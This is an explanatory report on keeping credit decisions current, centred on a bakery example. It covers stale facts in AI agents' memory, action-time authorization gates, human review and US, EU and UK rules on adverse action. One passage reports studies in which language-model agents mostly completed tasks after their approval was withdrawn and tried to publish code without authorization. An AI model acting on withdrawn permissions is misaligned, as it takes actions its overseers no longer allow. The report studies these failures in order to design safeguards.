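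Timans and colleagues cite an argument that an effective model should change the world around it, so a shift in the data can be a sign of success. Their test's false-alarm guarantee still holds when earlier results influence later decisions. But if a lender cuts limits after an alarm, the test then measures risk under the lower limits. Even if losses fall, the original limits may still be too high.

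Retraining can make this worse. Suppose a model predicts a 12% default rate for clients with a dominant buyer, the lender cuts their limits, and only 6% default. A model retrained on those outcomes may rate such clients as fairly safe and stop flagging them. The lender then restores the high limits. Leaving these clients out of the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would learn little about the risk that matters most.

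The best way to measure the effect of limit cuts is to make some of them at random. For example, if a lender's policy allows it to either cut or keep the limits of 1,000 flagged clients, it can cut the limits of 500 chosen at random and leave the other 500 unchanged for now.

| Invented results after a year | Limit cut | Limit unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who default | 60 (12%) | 50 (10%) |
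| Average loss per default | £18,000 | £45,000 |
| Average loss per client | £2,160 | £4,500 |

In this example, cutting limits roughly halves the lender's losses, even though the default rate is two percentage points higher. The 95% interval for that difference is about −2 to 6 points, so the lender would need a larger trial to tell whether the cuts pushed some clients into default. The trial should exclude clients with clear signs of fraud and those whose limits the lender's own policy requires it to cut.

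A lender that can't run such a trial should at least record each client's predicted risk and limit before it acts, and then the date and size of any cut. The re-decision sample avoids the problem if reviewers finish their decisions before anyone changes a limit, because it compares evidence with policy and doesn't use later outcomes.

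## Language-model agents that act on old facts about a client

A lender can learn in early July that the bakery has a dominant buyer and still raise the bakery's limit that week if the agent that manages limits works from notes or approvals that predate the June ledger. Most of the evidence on such agents comes from benchmarks, simulations and software tests, and little of it involves finance.

### Where old facts survive

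A language model retains nothing about a client from one task to the next, so the software around it has to supply the client's history each time. Old facts, and decisions based on them, can survive in five places:

- **Stored memories.** Many agents save short notes from earlier conversations and documents, such as "the bakery sells to a wide mix of cafés, hotels and shops", and search them when a new task arrives.
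- **Summaries.** When a case file gets too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. The words "well spread sales" may survive after the ledger behind them has gone.
- **Cached profiles.** The agent may read a saved copy of the client's record, including an old risk grade, to avoid looking it up again.
- **Queued actions.** An agent may prepare a limit increase on Tuesday that takes effect on Friday.
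- **Standing permissions.** The agent's right to raise the limit by 20% without asking dates from March.

New evidence has to reach all five. If the lender updates the bakery's record but not the queue, the limit still goes up on Friday.

Summaries are a particular risk because they can separate a conclusion from its source. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, reports a study of memories that keep an outdated conclusion but drop the evidence for it. The survey calls such a memory "confidently uncorrectable" and worse than an empty one. In that study, storing the source first fixed the problem.

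Software that updates memories can leave old ones behind. *StaleBench* (2026) tested several widely used memory libraries, including LangMem. In LangMem, a language model compares each new statement with similar stored ones and decides what to add or rewrite. LangMem ranked the current fact first for 77% of queries, but its score for outdated facts among the top five results was 14% to 17%. In another test, a smaller model marked a memory as updated without rewriting its text.

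Keeping only the latest value of a fact works well for simple changes. On a test of plain fact updates, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89% accuracy both for this rule and for a system that revokes old memories, compared with 63% for the same system without revocation. If the lender stores the largest buyer's share as a dated number in a named field, it can overwrite that number each month and doesn't need a language model to decide which value is current. Changes that nobody states are harder to handle.

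### The STALE benchmark

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a test made up of cases in which a user's later remark implies, but doesn't state, that an earlier fact is no longer true. Some conflicts are direct, with both remarks concerning the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In propagated conflicts, a change in one fact undermines a different one. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, so a plan for next week's commute shouldn't involve a bicycle.

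A lender could encounter both direct and implied conflicts with its notes on a client. If a new ledger shows that one buyer accounts for 60% of the bakery's sales, it directly contradicts a note that sales are well spread. If the owner instead mentions that a hotel group has asked the bakery to stop supplying rival hotels, the agent has to infer how this affects the bakery's dependence on one buyer.

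The benchmark has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. Language models wrote each pair of conflicting remarks, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed each pair in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). Each system received three queries per scenario, 1,200 in all. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall.

| Type of query | What a lender's staff might ask | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct conflicts | Gemini 3.1 Pro, propagated conflicts |
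|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | Are the bakery's sales still well spread? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | As sales are well spread, draft the case for a £60,000 limit. | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact but mentions neither | Recommend a limit for the bakery. | 71% | 55% |

Other models did much worse. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from China, scored 31.3% overall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

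The middle row matters most for a lender, because staff write requests based on what they last read in the file. A loan officer who remembers the March approval might well ask for a memo on a bakery with "well spread sales". The gap between 92% and 30% suggests that software should ask the agent whether each assumption still holds before passing on the officer's request. Chao and colleagues didn't test that sequence, because they sent each query separately.

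Adding a memory system often made no difference or made results worse. Of five systems tested with the older model GPT-4o-mini, only LightMem clearly improved on the model's own score, raising it from 8.7% to 17.8%. When a query assumed the old fact was still true, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but still gave a wrong answer in 99% of those cases.

The researchers traced much of this to how LightMem stored the evidence. When a new fact arrived, the software found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but judged that only 3.3% of those memories needed an update. It then kept both the old and new facts without marking which was current. When a query assumed the old fact, the old memory usually ranked first in the search results.

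The benchmark has weaknesses as evidence about lending. Its scenarios concern private life, and some of the intended inferences are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion indoors during a spell of dry heat. The agent is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be travelling. A lender in a similar position would usually do better to request a new document than to guess.

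### Settling conflicts when the evidence arrives

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that resolves conflicts when it stores a new fact instead of leaving them for the model to sort out later. It works in three steps:

1. It extracts possible changes from the new conversation. A language model compares them with the stored memories and decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
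2. It searches for other memories that the change could affect. A house move, for example, leads it to check memories about commuting.
3. When a request arrives, it answers from memories that are still active and treats stale ones as history. If the request assumes a stale fact, it blocks that assumption.

For the bakery, the June ledger's figure for the largest buyer would replace the old one. The search could then reach the risk grade, which the system would mark as unknown until the lender recalculated it. This label is useful because the lender may learn that the old grade is wrong before it has a new one.

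CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% alone. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from requests worded as if an old fact were still true, where it scored 78% on direct conflicts and 75% on propagated ones. On open requests it scored 32% and 43% respectively, below Gemini's 71% and 55%. CUPMEM's weaker underlying model may explain part of that gap.

Sun and He (2026) offer another explanation in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. A recommendation can depend on an old fact without stating it. A memo that proposes a £60,000 limit may discuss the bakery's receipts and payment record but never mention its buyers. A checker that looks up every claim in the memo will find them all true. When Sun and He used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as such a checker, it found only 38% of the outdated assumptions behind answers to open requests.

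An alternative method starts from the facts that have changed and tests the draft answer against each one. A language model proposes the changes, quoting the old and new values for each. Ordinary code then checks that each quotation appears in a stored entry and that the new entry is later than the old one. The code can't check whether the new fact replaces the old one, so that judgement still depends on the language model.

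With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, this method scored 73.6% on the full STALE benchmark, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version of the same tool. A control version with the same evidence and the same number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from checking the changes. The method did not improve results on a harder set of 120 scenarios. A lender could use the same approach with its assumption table by testing every draft decision against each row, including rows the draft does not mention.

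### An agent that returns to a case

Agents also return to cases they left weeks earlier. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a team in which one agent leaves, four others change the shared facts, and the first agent returns with its old notes. The returning agent brings back stale facts if it reloads all its notes, and loses facts that still hold if it starts with an empty memory.

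TRACE instead compares the saved notes with everything that happened during the absence. It rejects any note that later events have replaced or undermined, and it blocks the return if the remaining notes don't cover the agent's open tasks. In one set of tests, it kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected more than 98% of the invalid information. It didn't consistently help when the record already stated that a new fact had replaced an old one, which agrees with the result from *TEPA*.

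Xiong and colleagues also adapted STALE's propagated conflicts to this setting. TRACE scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, 54.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 52.3% with Qwen3.5-122B. These scores were 18 to 28 percentage points above the best simpler method for each model. They aren't directly comparable with the original 55.2% because the task had changed. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the original scores mainly describe models from the start of the year.

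On a smaller set of the same conflicts, CUPMEM scored 80.6% with the Qwen model, compared with 58.9% for TRACE. But CUPMEM used about two million tokens per case, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as the simplest methods. That may be affordable for a large business loan but not for every small credit-card account.

### Conclusions that rest on a withdrawn fact

Correcting a fact leaves in place the conclusions that people or agents drew from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*PACMI*, October 2026) published a method for finding these conclusions. It stores memories as a network, with links that record which memories support others and which decisions used them. When new evidence replaces a memory, it follows the links from that memory and gives each affected record a new status.

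| Record in the bakery's file | Connection to the new evidence | Status after the June ledger |
|---|---|---|
| May ledger: no buyer above 30% | The June ledger replaces it | Superseded |
| "Sales are well spread" | The May ledger supported it | Needs verification |
| Recommendation to raise the limit | It used that conclusion | Historical only |
| Other debts are below £30,000 | None | Active |

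The status affects what information the model receives. The software ranks active records higher and superseded ones lower for questions about the present, and does the opposite for questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume a superseded fact and, when it finds one, adds the old and current facts to the model's instructions.

PACMI never deletes the old record, which a lender will need when an auditor asks why it approved a client. Wang and colleagues compared PACMI with a system in which a language model rewrote outdated memories. PACMI answered every question about the past correctly, while the other system answered only 42% correctly because it had erased the earlier values.

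The researchers built 100 test cases in five areas, one of which was finance and recommendations. Each case had six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that assumed an outdated fact and one about the past. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, and the best competing method answered 90%. The difference came entirely from questions that assumed an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97% and the other method 71%.

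Most of this advantage came from the check on the question. Without it, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact, up from 3. Without the step that follows the links, it made 11 errors across all 300 questions, also up from 3, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). This step had little opportunity to help, since each case had only six memories and the model usually received the new evidence anyway. The result might differ for a client file with thousands of entries.

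The researchers also gave PACMI the correct links, so the study doesn't show that software can work them out from ordinary notes. A lender has an advantage over a general-purpose assistant here, because its assumption table already records which evidence supports each assumption, and its software can log which assumptions the agent used in each decision. Recording a link at the time of the decision should be much easier than reconstructing it a year later.

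### Checking the facts again before acting

An agent with an accurate memory can still carry out an action it prepared before the facts changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem as authorization decay, in which a permission that was justified when granted gradually loses its justification but continues to work. One example is the $4,800 insurance payout described earlier, which was approved before a new estimate raised the loss to $7,200.

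The remedy is an action-time check, a test made just before an action takes effect that the facts and permissions behind it still hold. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published a detailed scheme for such checks in November 2026. It works as follows:

1. A person sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. For the bakery, that is a 20% increase in the limit.
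2. The software selects evidence that is both valid and applicable. Valid evidence is genuine and hasn't expired. Applicable evidence also fits present conditions.
3. The lender's policy turns that evidence into the agent's current permissions, which can be narrower than the ceiling but never wider.
4. Whenever those permissions change, a version number goes up by one. Each approved action carries the number that was current when the agent got approval.
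5. A gate outside the agent's control compares the two numbers before the action takes effect and rejects the action if they differ.

Suppose that on 1 July the agent prepares to raise the bakery's limit to £60,000. It relies on the May ledger, in which no buyer accounts for more than 30% of sales. The software approves the increase under version 7 and schedules it for 7 July. On 4 July the June ledger arrives and shows that one buyer accounts for 60% of sales.

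The May ledger is still valid because it is genuine and less than 45 days old, but it no longer applies because it describes the bakery when it had many buyers. Under the lender's policy, the agent therefore loses permission to raise this limit, and the version number becomes 8. On 7 July the gate rejects the queued increase because it carries version 7. The agent can resubmit the increase, but the increase will need a new approval based on the June ledger.

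The version number never decreases. If the lender restores the agent's permission in August, the number becomes 9, and the old request remains invalid. Updates that don't affect the agent's permissions, such as a new telephone number for the bakery, don't change the version number or affect queued requests.

Shajari tested the scheme on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the evidence remained valid but no longer applied. The agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost its permission to trade live. The original limit and the permission were restored when the market returned to those conditions. In another test, the gate rejected an order approved under an older version, so the order never reached the broker.

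In another test, Shajari replaced the trading agent's model with one that had undergone less testing, and the agent's permissions shrank. A lender could similarly reduce an agent's permissions when a supplier updates the language model that rates the lender's clients. Shajari also gave two policies the same evidence, and one cut the maximum order to $1,000 while the other allowed $5,000. A lender would therefore still have to decide how cautious a policy the scheme should enforce.

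These tests cover one simulated trading domain, with no real broker and no lending. They show that the software follows its own rules in a handful of prepared situations, but not how often it would stop a harmful action or block a useful one.

The gate also can't catch a change that nobody has observed. If the June ledger arrives on 8 July instead of 4 July, the version is still 7 when the increase takes effect, so the gate lets it through. The action-time check helps the agent respond sooner once the lender discovers a change. To discover the bakery's change sooner, the lender still depends on its event triggers and on expiry dates for evidence.

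A practical difficulty is deciding how much each version number should cover. Shajari's prototype uses one number for all the permissions an agent holds from one person or organisation. If a lender's agent handled 10,000 clients under one number, a change in the bakery's ledger would invalidate the queued actions for all of them. Shajari mentions narrower version numbers as a possible extension, and a lender would probably want one for each client.

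### Making the check and the change one step

Even a correct check made just before the action can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose the gate reads version 7 at noon, the June ledger raises the version to 8 a hundredth of a second later, and the gate then writes the new limit, relying on its earlier check.

The lender can close the gap by making the check and the write one atomic step, so that nothing else can happen between them. The software sends the database a single instruction to set the limit to £60,000 only if the bakery's version is still 7. This works when the version and the limit are in the same database or in systems that can complete a change together.

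The limit also needs a version number. A credit officer might cut the bakery's limit to £20,000 while the agent's increase is waiting. If the agent's instruction sets the limit to £60,000, it will overwrite the officer's decision. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, using coding agents that queue changes to shared files. Their defence ties each approval to the version of the file the approver saw. It blocked all 160 conflicting changes in a controlled test.

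Matching the record's version isn't enough, because the bakery's file might be exactly as it was on 1 July even though the officer who approved the increase has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, therefore requires the final step to confirm together that the approval is still live, the facts behind it are current, any earlier steps are complete, and the action is exactly the one approved. All of these must belong to the same approval. A live approval based on the May ledger can't authorise an increase just because a newer ledger is now on file.

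When approvals and client records are in separate systems, one database instruction can't check both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation that expires after a short time. The approval system issues it for one exact action, and the client database uses it up in the same step that changes the limit.

Payments to another bank are harder because the lender can check its own records immediately before sending the payment, but usually can't include those records in the other bank's transaction. Once the other bank has irrevocably accepted the payment, a new version number in the lender's records won't reverse it. For large payments, a short delay before release gives late evidence time to arrive.

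Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice a lost approval without such a gate. Five language models worked through 18 tasks with instructions that stated the authorization rule. Without an alert that an approval had changed, all five mostly completed the tasks anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

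Notices are therefore worth sending, because an agent that receives one can look for an alternative. In a set of software-release tasks, the three stronger models tried to publish code after somebody had withdrawn their approval. An ordinary system accepted all 12 releases, while a protected one accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a separate test location they had permission to use. In the bakery's case, a refused agent could ask for a new sales analysis or prepare the file for a credit officer.

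### The cost of too many checks

Comparing version numbers adds very little time. Santos-Grueiro's checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Rechecking facts with a language model takes more computation. PACMI made 400 extra model calls in its test, while the competing methods that update their memories made 100. Sun and He's method needs six calls to audit an answer and a seventh if it has to rewrite the answer.

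Human review is the most expensive part of checking an agent's actions. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and a credit officer needs two minutes to confirm each one, the reviews take 67 hours a day, or about nine full-time officers. If software asks for confirmation only when an assumption has changed or expired, and that applies to 3% of the actions, the reviews take two hours a day.

Too many approval requests can also weaken the checks. Surapani and colleagues warn that excessive reauthorization tires approvers and encourages broad grants such as "remember my approval". An officer who has confirmed 200 harmless changes in a morning may not read the next one and may welcome a button that stops the requests. If the officer uses it, the lender has a permission that nobody revisits, which is the problem the checks were supposed to solve.

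*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares several ways to decide when to recheck an old permission. If access lasts for a whole session, the permission is never rechecked, while confirming every action rechecks it at each step. A third option cancels the permission if anything in the agent's stored state has changed, which catches every change but also rejects many harmless ones.

A better rule is to recheck only the assumptions that the action depends on. A change in the bakery's buyers, receipts or debts should stop a limit increase but not a reminder about a late document. The assumption table supplies most of this information, but somebody has to decide which rows matter for each type of action, and the gate won't check any row they leave out.

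Standing approvals can still be useful if they include their own conditions. Santos-Grueiro accepts an "always allow" rule as long as the approval system checks each exact action against the rule's recorded scope. A credit officer could approve increases of up to 20% in total for any client that still meets every assumption in its table, provided none has passed its expiry date. The software would check those conditions for every increase without asking the officer again. The bakery would stop qualifying when the June ledger arrived.

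## Responding to a detected change and testing the monitoring

On 4 July the June ledger shows that one buyer now provides 60% of the bakery's sales, and the queued limit increase later fails its action-time check. The lender still has to decide what to do about the £50,000 the bakery can already draw. It has several options, which it can combine.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
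| Refresh the data | The signal is weak or old, or a feed has gone quiet | A second source may repeat the first one's error |
| Ask the client | The data are ambiguous and the client knows the answer | It takes time, and could warn a suspected money launderer |
| Pause increases | An assumption has failed or expired | Sound clients wait longer for extra credit |
| Narrow the policy envelope | The change is real, but some automatic actions are still safe | Somebody has to set new limits for each action |
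| Require human approval | The evidence conflicts or the case needs judgement | It uses staff time, and tired reviewers miss errors |
| Withdraw the approval | The change is confirmed and a large loss is likely | It can ruin a sound client |

Pausing automatic increases, narrowing the envelope and requiring approval restrict the agent but leave the client's existing credit in place, so software can take these steps as soon as an alert arrives. Withdrawing credit restricts the client, so a person should usually decide. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), the head of Taktile, a company that sells decision software, similarly argues that firms still need human review where judgement matters. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.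 The last column of the assumption table is a good place to record those choices, so that nobody has to improvise them during an incident.

### How sure the lender needs to be

The right response depends on how likely it is that the assumption has failed, how much harm waiting would do, and how much harm a wrong restriction would do. Let p be the probability that the assumption has failed, B the loss that a restriction prevents if it has, and C the harm that the restriction causes if it hasn't. The restriction is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

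p > C/(B + C).

The figures below are illustrative. The first two rows use the earlier assumption that a dominant buyer raises the yearly chance of default by eight percentage points.

| Restriction while the lender checks | Loss prevented if the change is real | Harm if it isn't | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a £10,000 increase for a month | £67 | £15 | 18% |
| Stop a client drawing its last £30,000 for a month | £200 | £2,000 | 91% |
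| Hold a £6 million payment for a day | £6 million | £5,000 | 0.08% |

In the earlier example of event triggers, 30% of alerts were correct. An alert that accurate justifies delaying an increase, but is far too weak to justify stopping drawings. It would easily justify holding a payment like those into Customer A's account at Nationwide, because the money might be gone the next day. HMRC suspended Child Benefit on a signal that was right 39% of the time, even though a wrongful suspension does serious harm to a family that depends on the money.

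The loss from waiting also depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that problems can compound if an agent keeps acting within a bank's systems. If the agent could grant three more increases before staff finish the check, B should include the expected loss on all three. Pausing the agent's increases removes most of that risk and gives staff time to investigate.

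### Restoring a permission

Suppose the agent may raise a client's credit limit whenever the latest monthly ledger shows no buyer above 30% of sales. If the largest buyer's share averages exactly 30%, with a monthly standard deviation of three percentage points, each ledger is equally likely to show it above or below the threshold. The permission would switch on or off about six times a year. A limit raised while the share was below 30% would stay raised after the share went back above it, so the client's credit could grow even though its risk had not improved.

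A thermostat avoids this problem by turning the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, a gap that engineers call hysteresis. The lender can do the same by pausing increases when the share passes 30% and allowing them again only after the share is below 25% in three consecutive ledgers. The client in the example would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing that test in any given three months, compared with 86% for a client whose largest buyer's share had really fallen to an average of 20%.

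The evidence for restoring a permission should concern the assumption that failed and date from after the failure. If the bakery goes six months without a new alert or a missed payment, the lender has learned very little about the bakery's dependence on one buyer. Lower losses may also result from the restriction itself. The trading agent in Shajari's tests regained its permissions when the market returned to the tested conditions. If the market hovered at the edge of those conditions, the same rule could switch the permissions on and off, and every switch would cancel the agent's queued actions.

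Slow restoration can also harm a sound client, which may lose business while it waits. The lender can reduce that harm by telling the client exactly which evidence it needs, accepting that evidence early, and setting itself a deadline for the decision.

### The bakery in June and in the following March

The software pauses automatic increases on the day the June ledger arrives. The 60% figure could still be a mistake, such as a batch of invoices posted to the wrong buyer. The lender checks it against the payers' names on the bank statements and asks the bakery for the buyer's contract. Receipts are steady and the bakery is paying on time, so the lender has no reason to stop the bakery's drawings.

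A credit officer then decides whether to change the limit. If the buyer has committed to a year of orders, the officer might keep the limit at £50,000 and set a recheck for before the contract ends. If the buyer can leave without notice, the officer can apply the ratio implied by the original approval, where the full limit equalled about 1.8 months of the receipts left after losing the largest buyer. The bakery would now keep £16,000 a month after that loss, so the same ratio gives a limit of about £28,500. If the bakery has already drawn £35,000, an immediate cut would leave it over its limit, so the officer would do better to lower the limit in steps as the bakery repays.

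By the annual review in March, receipts have averaged about £35,000 a month since September. If the same buyer still provides 60% of them, losing that buyer would leave the bakery with £14,000 a month, and the ratio gives a limit of £25,000. A lender that cut the limit in the summer now needs to cut it by another £3,500. One that did nothing until the review has to halve the limit at once, when the bakery's sales are already falling.

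Suppose instead that the bakery has found new customers, and its last three ledgers show no buyer above 25%. The buyer-share assumption has passed its test, but average receipts are still below the £36,000 threshold, so the agent should not get its old permission back. The officer can issue a new approval based on receipts of £35,000 and a 30% ceiling on the largest buyer. The ratio supports a limit of £43,750 on those receipts, and later monitoring should compare the bakery with the figures in the new approval.

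### What US lenders owe a client whose terms worsen

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), ending an account or worsening its terms counts as "adverse action" unless the change affects all or substantially all accounts of that class. Refusing an increase that the client applied for also counts, but action connected with inactivity or a current default or delinquency on the account does not. A lender that cuts the bakery's limit early because of its sales ledger therefore owes it notice, but may owe none if it waits until the bakery misses a payment.

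Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days after adverse action on an existing account to notify the client, so the client may learn of a cut weeks after it happened. The notice must either give the main reasons or explain the right to ask for them. A reason such as "internal policy" or "failed to reach a qualifying score" is too vague, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

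These rules also cover business credit, with some differences. A business with revenue of $1 million or less in its previous financial year gets most of the consumer protections, but the lender may give its decision orally. The lender must notify a larger business within a reasonable time, and must give written reasons if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days. The bakery, with receipts of about £480,000 a year, would fall in the smaller group if it were American.

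When a lender uses a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. Regulation B allows a lender to notify only the main borrower on a joint account. However, Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to notify every consumer it acts against because of a consumer report.

Using an agent makes it harder to give accurate reasons, because a language model that explains a credit cut afterwards may name a plausible factor that played no part in it. The lender should therefore base the notice on a log of the assumptions that failed. The CFPB withdrew a circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but this did not change Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons. A new version of Regulation B took effect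 in July 2026. The main changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the notice rules.

### Automated decisions in the EU and Britain

European law concentrates on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect an individual, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions, Chambers reports. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according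 to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Britain has moved away from that model. New Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They generally allow solely automated decisions as long as the firm tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that stricter rules apply where a decision uses special category data, such as health information. A life insurer would therefore face tighter limits than most lenders. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final.

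Both sets of rules protect individuals, so they would cover the 58-year-old investor who lost a job and a baker who is a sole trader, but not a bakery that is a limited company. Under the British rules, a decision also counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a lender can't avoid the safeguards by having an officer click "approve" on every cut.

It makes sense to offer companies similar treatment even where the law doesn't require it. In a useful notice, the lender would tell the bakery that one buyer accounts for 60% of sales in its June ledger, that the lender's limit is 30%, and what evidence would change the decision. If the owner replies that the "buyer" is a payment processor acting for 40 cafés, the lender has found a false alert and probably a fault in its trigger. Successful challenges are therefore worth counting alongside other monitoring results.

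### Testing the whole chain with known changes

A feed, a trigger and a review team can each pass their own tests while the limit still fails to change. Nationwide's problems with Customer A arose largely between its systems. A seeded-change test checks every step together by inserting changes that the tester knows about:

1. Copy a set of client records under false names. Make sure that nothing done to them can move money or send messages to real clients.
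2. Choose a random date for each of half the test clients, and make one assumption fail on that date. Leave the other half unchanged.
3. Deliver the change in the form that the real source would use. For the bakery, this means adding invoices to the accounting feed. If the tester edits the "largest buyer" field directly, the test will skip the step that calculates it.
4. Put the resulting alerts in the normal queue, without telling reviewers which cases are tests.
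5. Record the times of the change, the alert, the first human look, the decision and the new limit.

Some of the inserted changes should be easy to miss or misread. A ledger might arrive twice or stop arriving, receipts might fall by £250 a month, or the owner might mention the new buyer only in an email about something else.

The lender can also replay past cases one day at a time, using only the information available on each date. A bank could replay the payments to Stunt & Co and see whether its current system would restrict the account after the first £8.9 million, after the October meeting about the joint venture, or not at all. If the system uses a language model, the tester should disguise the names and dates, because the model's training data may include published reports of how the case ended. The tester should also run each case several times, since the model's answers can vary.

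Replays include only changes that somebody eventually discovered, and seeded tests include only changes the tester thought of, so the lender still needs a re-decision sample to find others.

### A scorecard with fast alerts and slow cuts

Suppose a lender with daily data feeds inserts 200 changes, 50 for each of the four assumptions in the bakery's table, and tracks each one until an alert arrives or 60 days pass. It measures alert precision and evidence age on its live clients. All the figures are invented.

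| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes missed after 60 days | 10% or less | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Detection delay, median | 7 days | 4 days |
| Detection delay, 90th percentile | 30 days | 26 days |
| Live alerts that proved correct | 30% or more | 35% |
| Assumptions with evidence past its expiry date | 5% or less | 4% |
| Alert to changed limit, median | 7 days | 33 days |
| Alert to changed limit, 90th percentile | 14 days | 61 days |
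| Limit increases granted after an alert | 0 | 11 |

A client's limit typically changes a month after the alert, and in the meantime the agent has raised the limits of 11 clients whose approvals were already stale. The first five rows don't show this, so a manager who saw only those rows would conclude that the monitoring works.

The recorded time from alert to changed limit averages 35 days. An alert waits 3 days in the queue, the officer takes 12 days to collect documents and decide, a second approval takes 5 days, and the new limit waits 15 days for a monthly system update. At the earlier figure of £4,000 a year for an unnoticed change, four days of detection delay cost about £44 and 35 days of response time cost about £384. Updating limits daily would cut the response time by about two weeks, and pausing increases as soon as an alert is raised would have prevented all 11 increases. A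 more sensitive trigger would save a few days at most and add false alerts.

Several of these measures are easy to miscalculate. For example, the delay percentiles should cover all 200 changes, with each of the 16 missed changes counted as taking longer than 60 days to detect. If the lender leaves out the missed changes, failing to detect more hard cases will make the system look faster.

An overall miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one assumption. If 12 of the 16 misses involve new borrowing, the lender is missing 24% of those changes and less than 3% of the others. With only 50 tests per assumption, these rates are rough, but the difference is large enough to justify checking the credit-bureau feed.

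The lender has to measure alert precision on live clients because half the test clients have changed, compared with 5% of live clients. If the triggers catch 92% of changes and fire on 9% of unchanged clients, 91% of alerts will be correct in the test but only 35% will be correct among live clients. To measure evidence age, the lender should compare each fact with its own expiry date instead of averaging across the file.

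### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has stopped checking. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who miss mistakes by AI models that are usually right. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Amazon's top security engineer, who argues that human review breaks down with repetition, as saying, "Humans are not terribly consistent." *Checking, checking* (Sandle, 2026) draws a similar warning from a survey. These articles report concerns and opinions, and they don't measure how many errors bank reviewers miss.

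The research on automation in general is stronger. *The Better the Autopilot, the Worse the Pilot* (Reszka, 2026) cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey. The review found complacency among both experts and novices, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice did not overcome it. Reszka recommends regularly switching the automation off and doing the task by hand. That should preserve reviewers' skill, but it may not make them more attentive to the 200th alert of the day.

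A lender can use seeded errors to measure how attentively an officer reviews the agent's proposals. Suppose the officer reviews 1,000 proposals a month and 5 of them are wrong. An officer who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of attention. If the lender adds 20 proposals that it knows to be wrong and the officer rejects 12, the catch rate is about 60%, and two of the five real errors probably get through each month. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, ranging from about 39% to 81%, so the lender should combine results from several months or officers. It must also block the seeded proposals from taking effect.

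The seeded errors may help in themselves, because the officer now meets a wrong proposal about once in 40 cases instead of once in 200. Several other changes are worth testing in the same way:

- The officer sees the evidence and chooses a limit before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The officer has to enter a fact from the newest document, such as the largest buyer's share, before approving.
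- Software approves cases in which no assumption has changed or expired, so the officer gets fewer cases and a larger share of them need thought.

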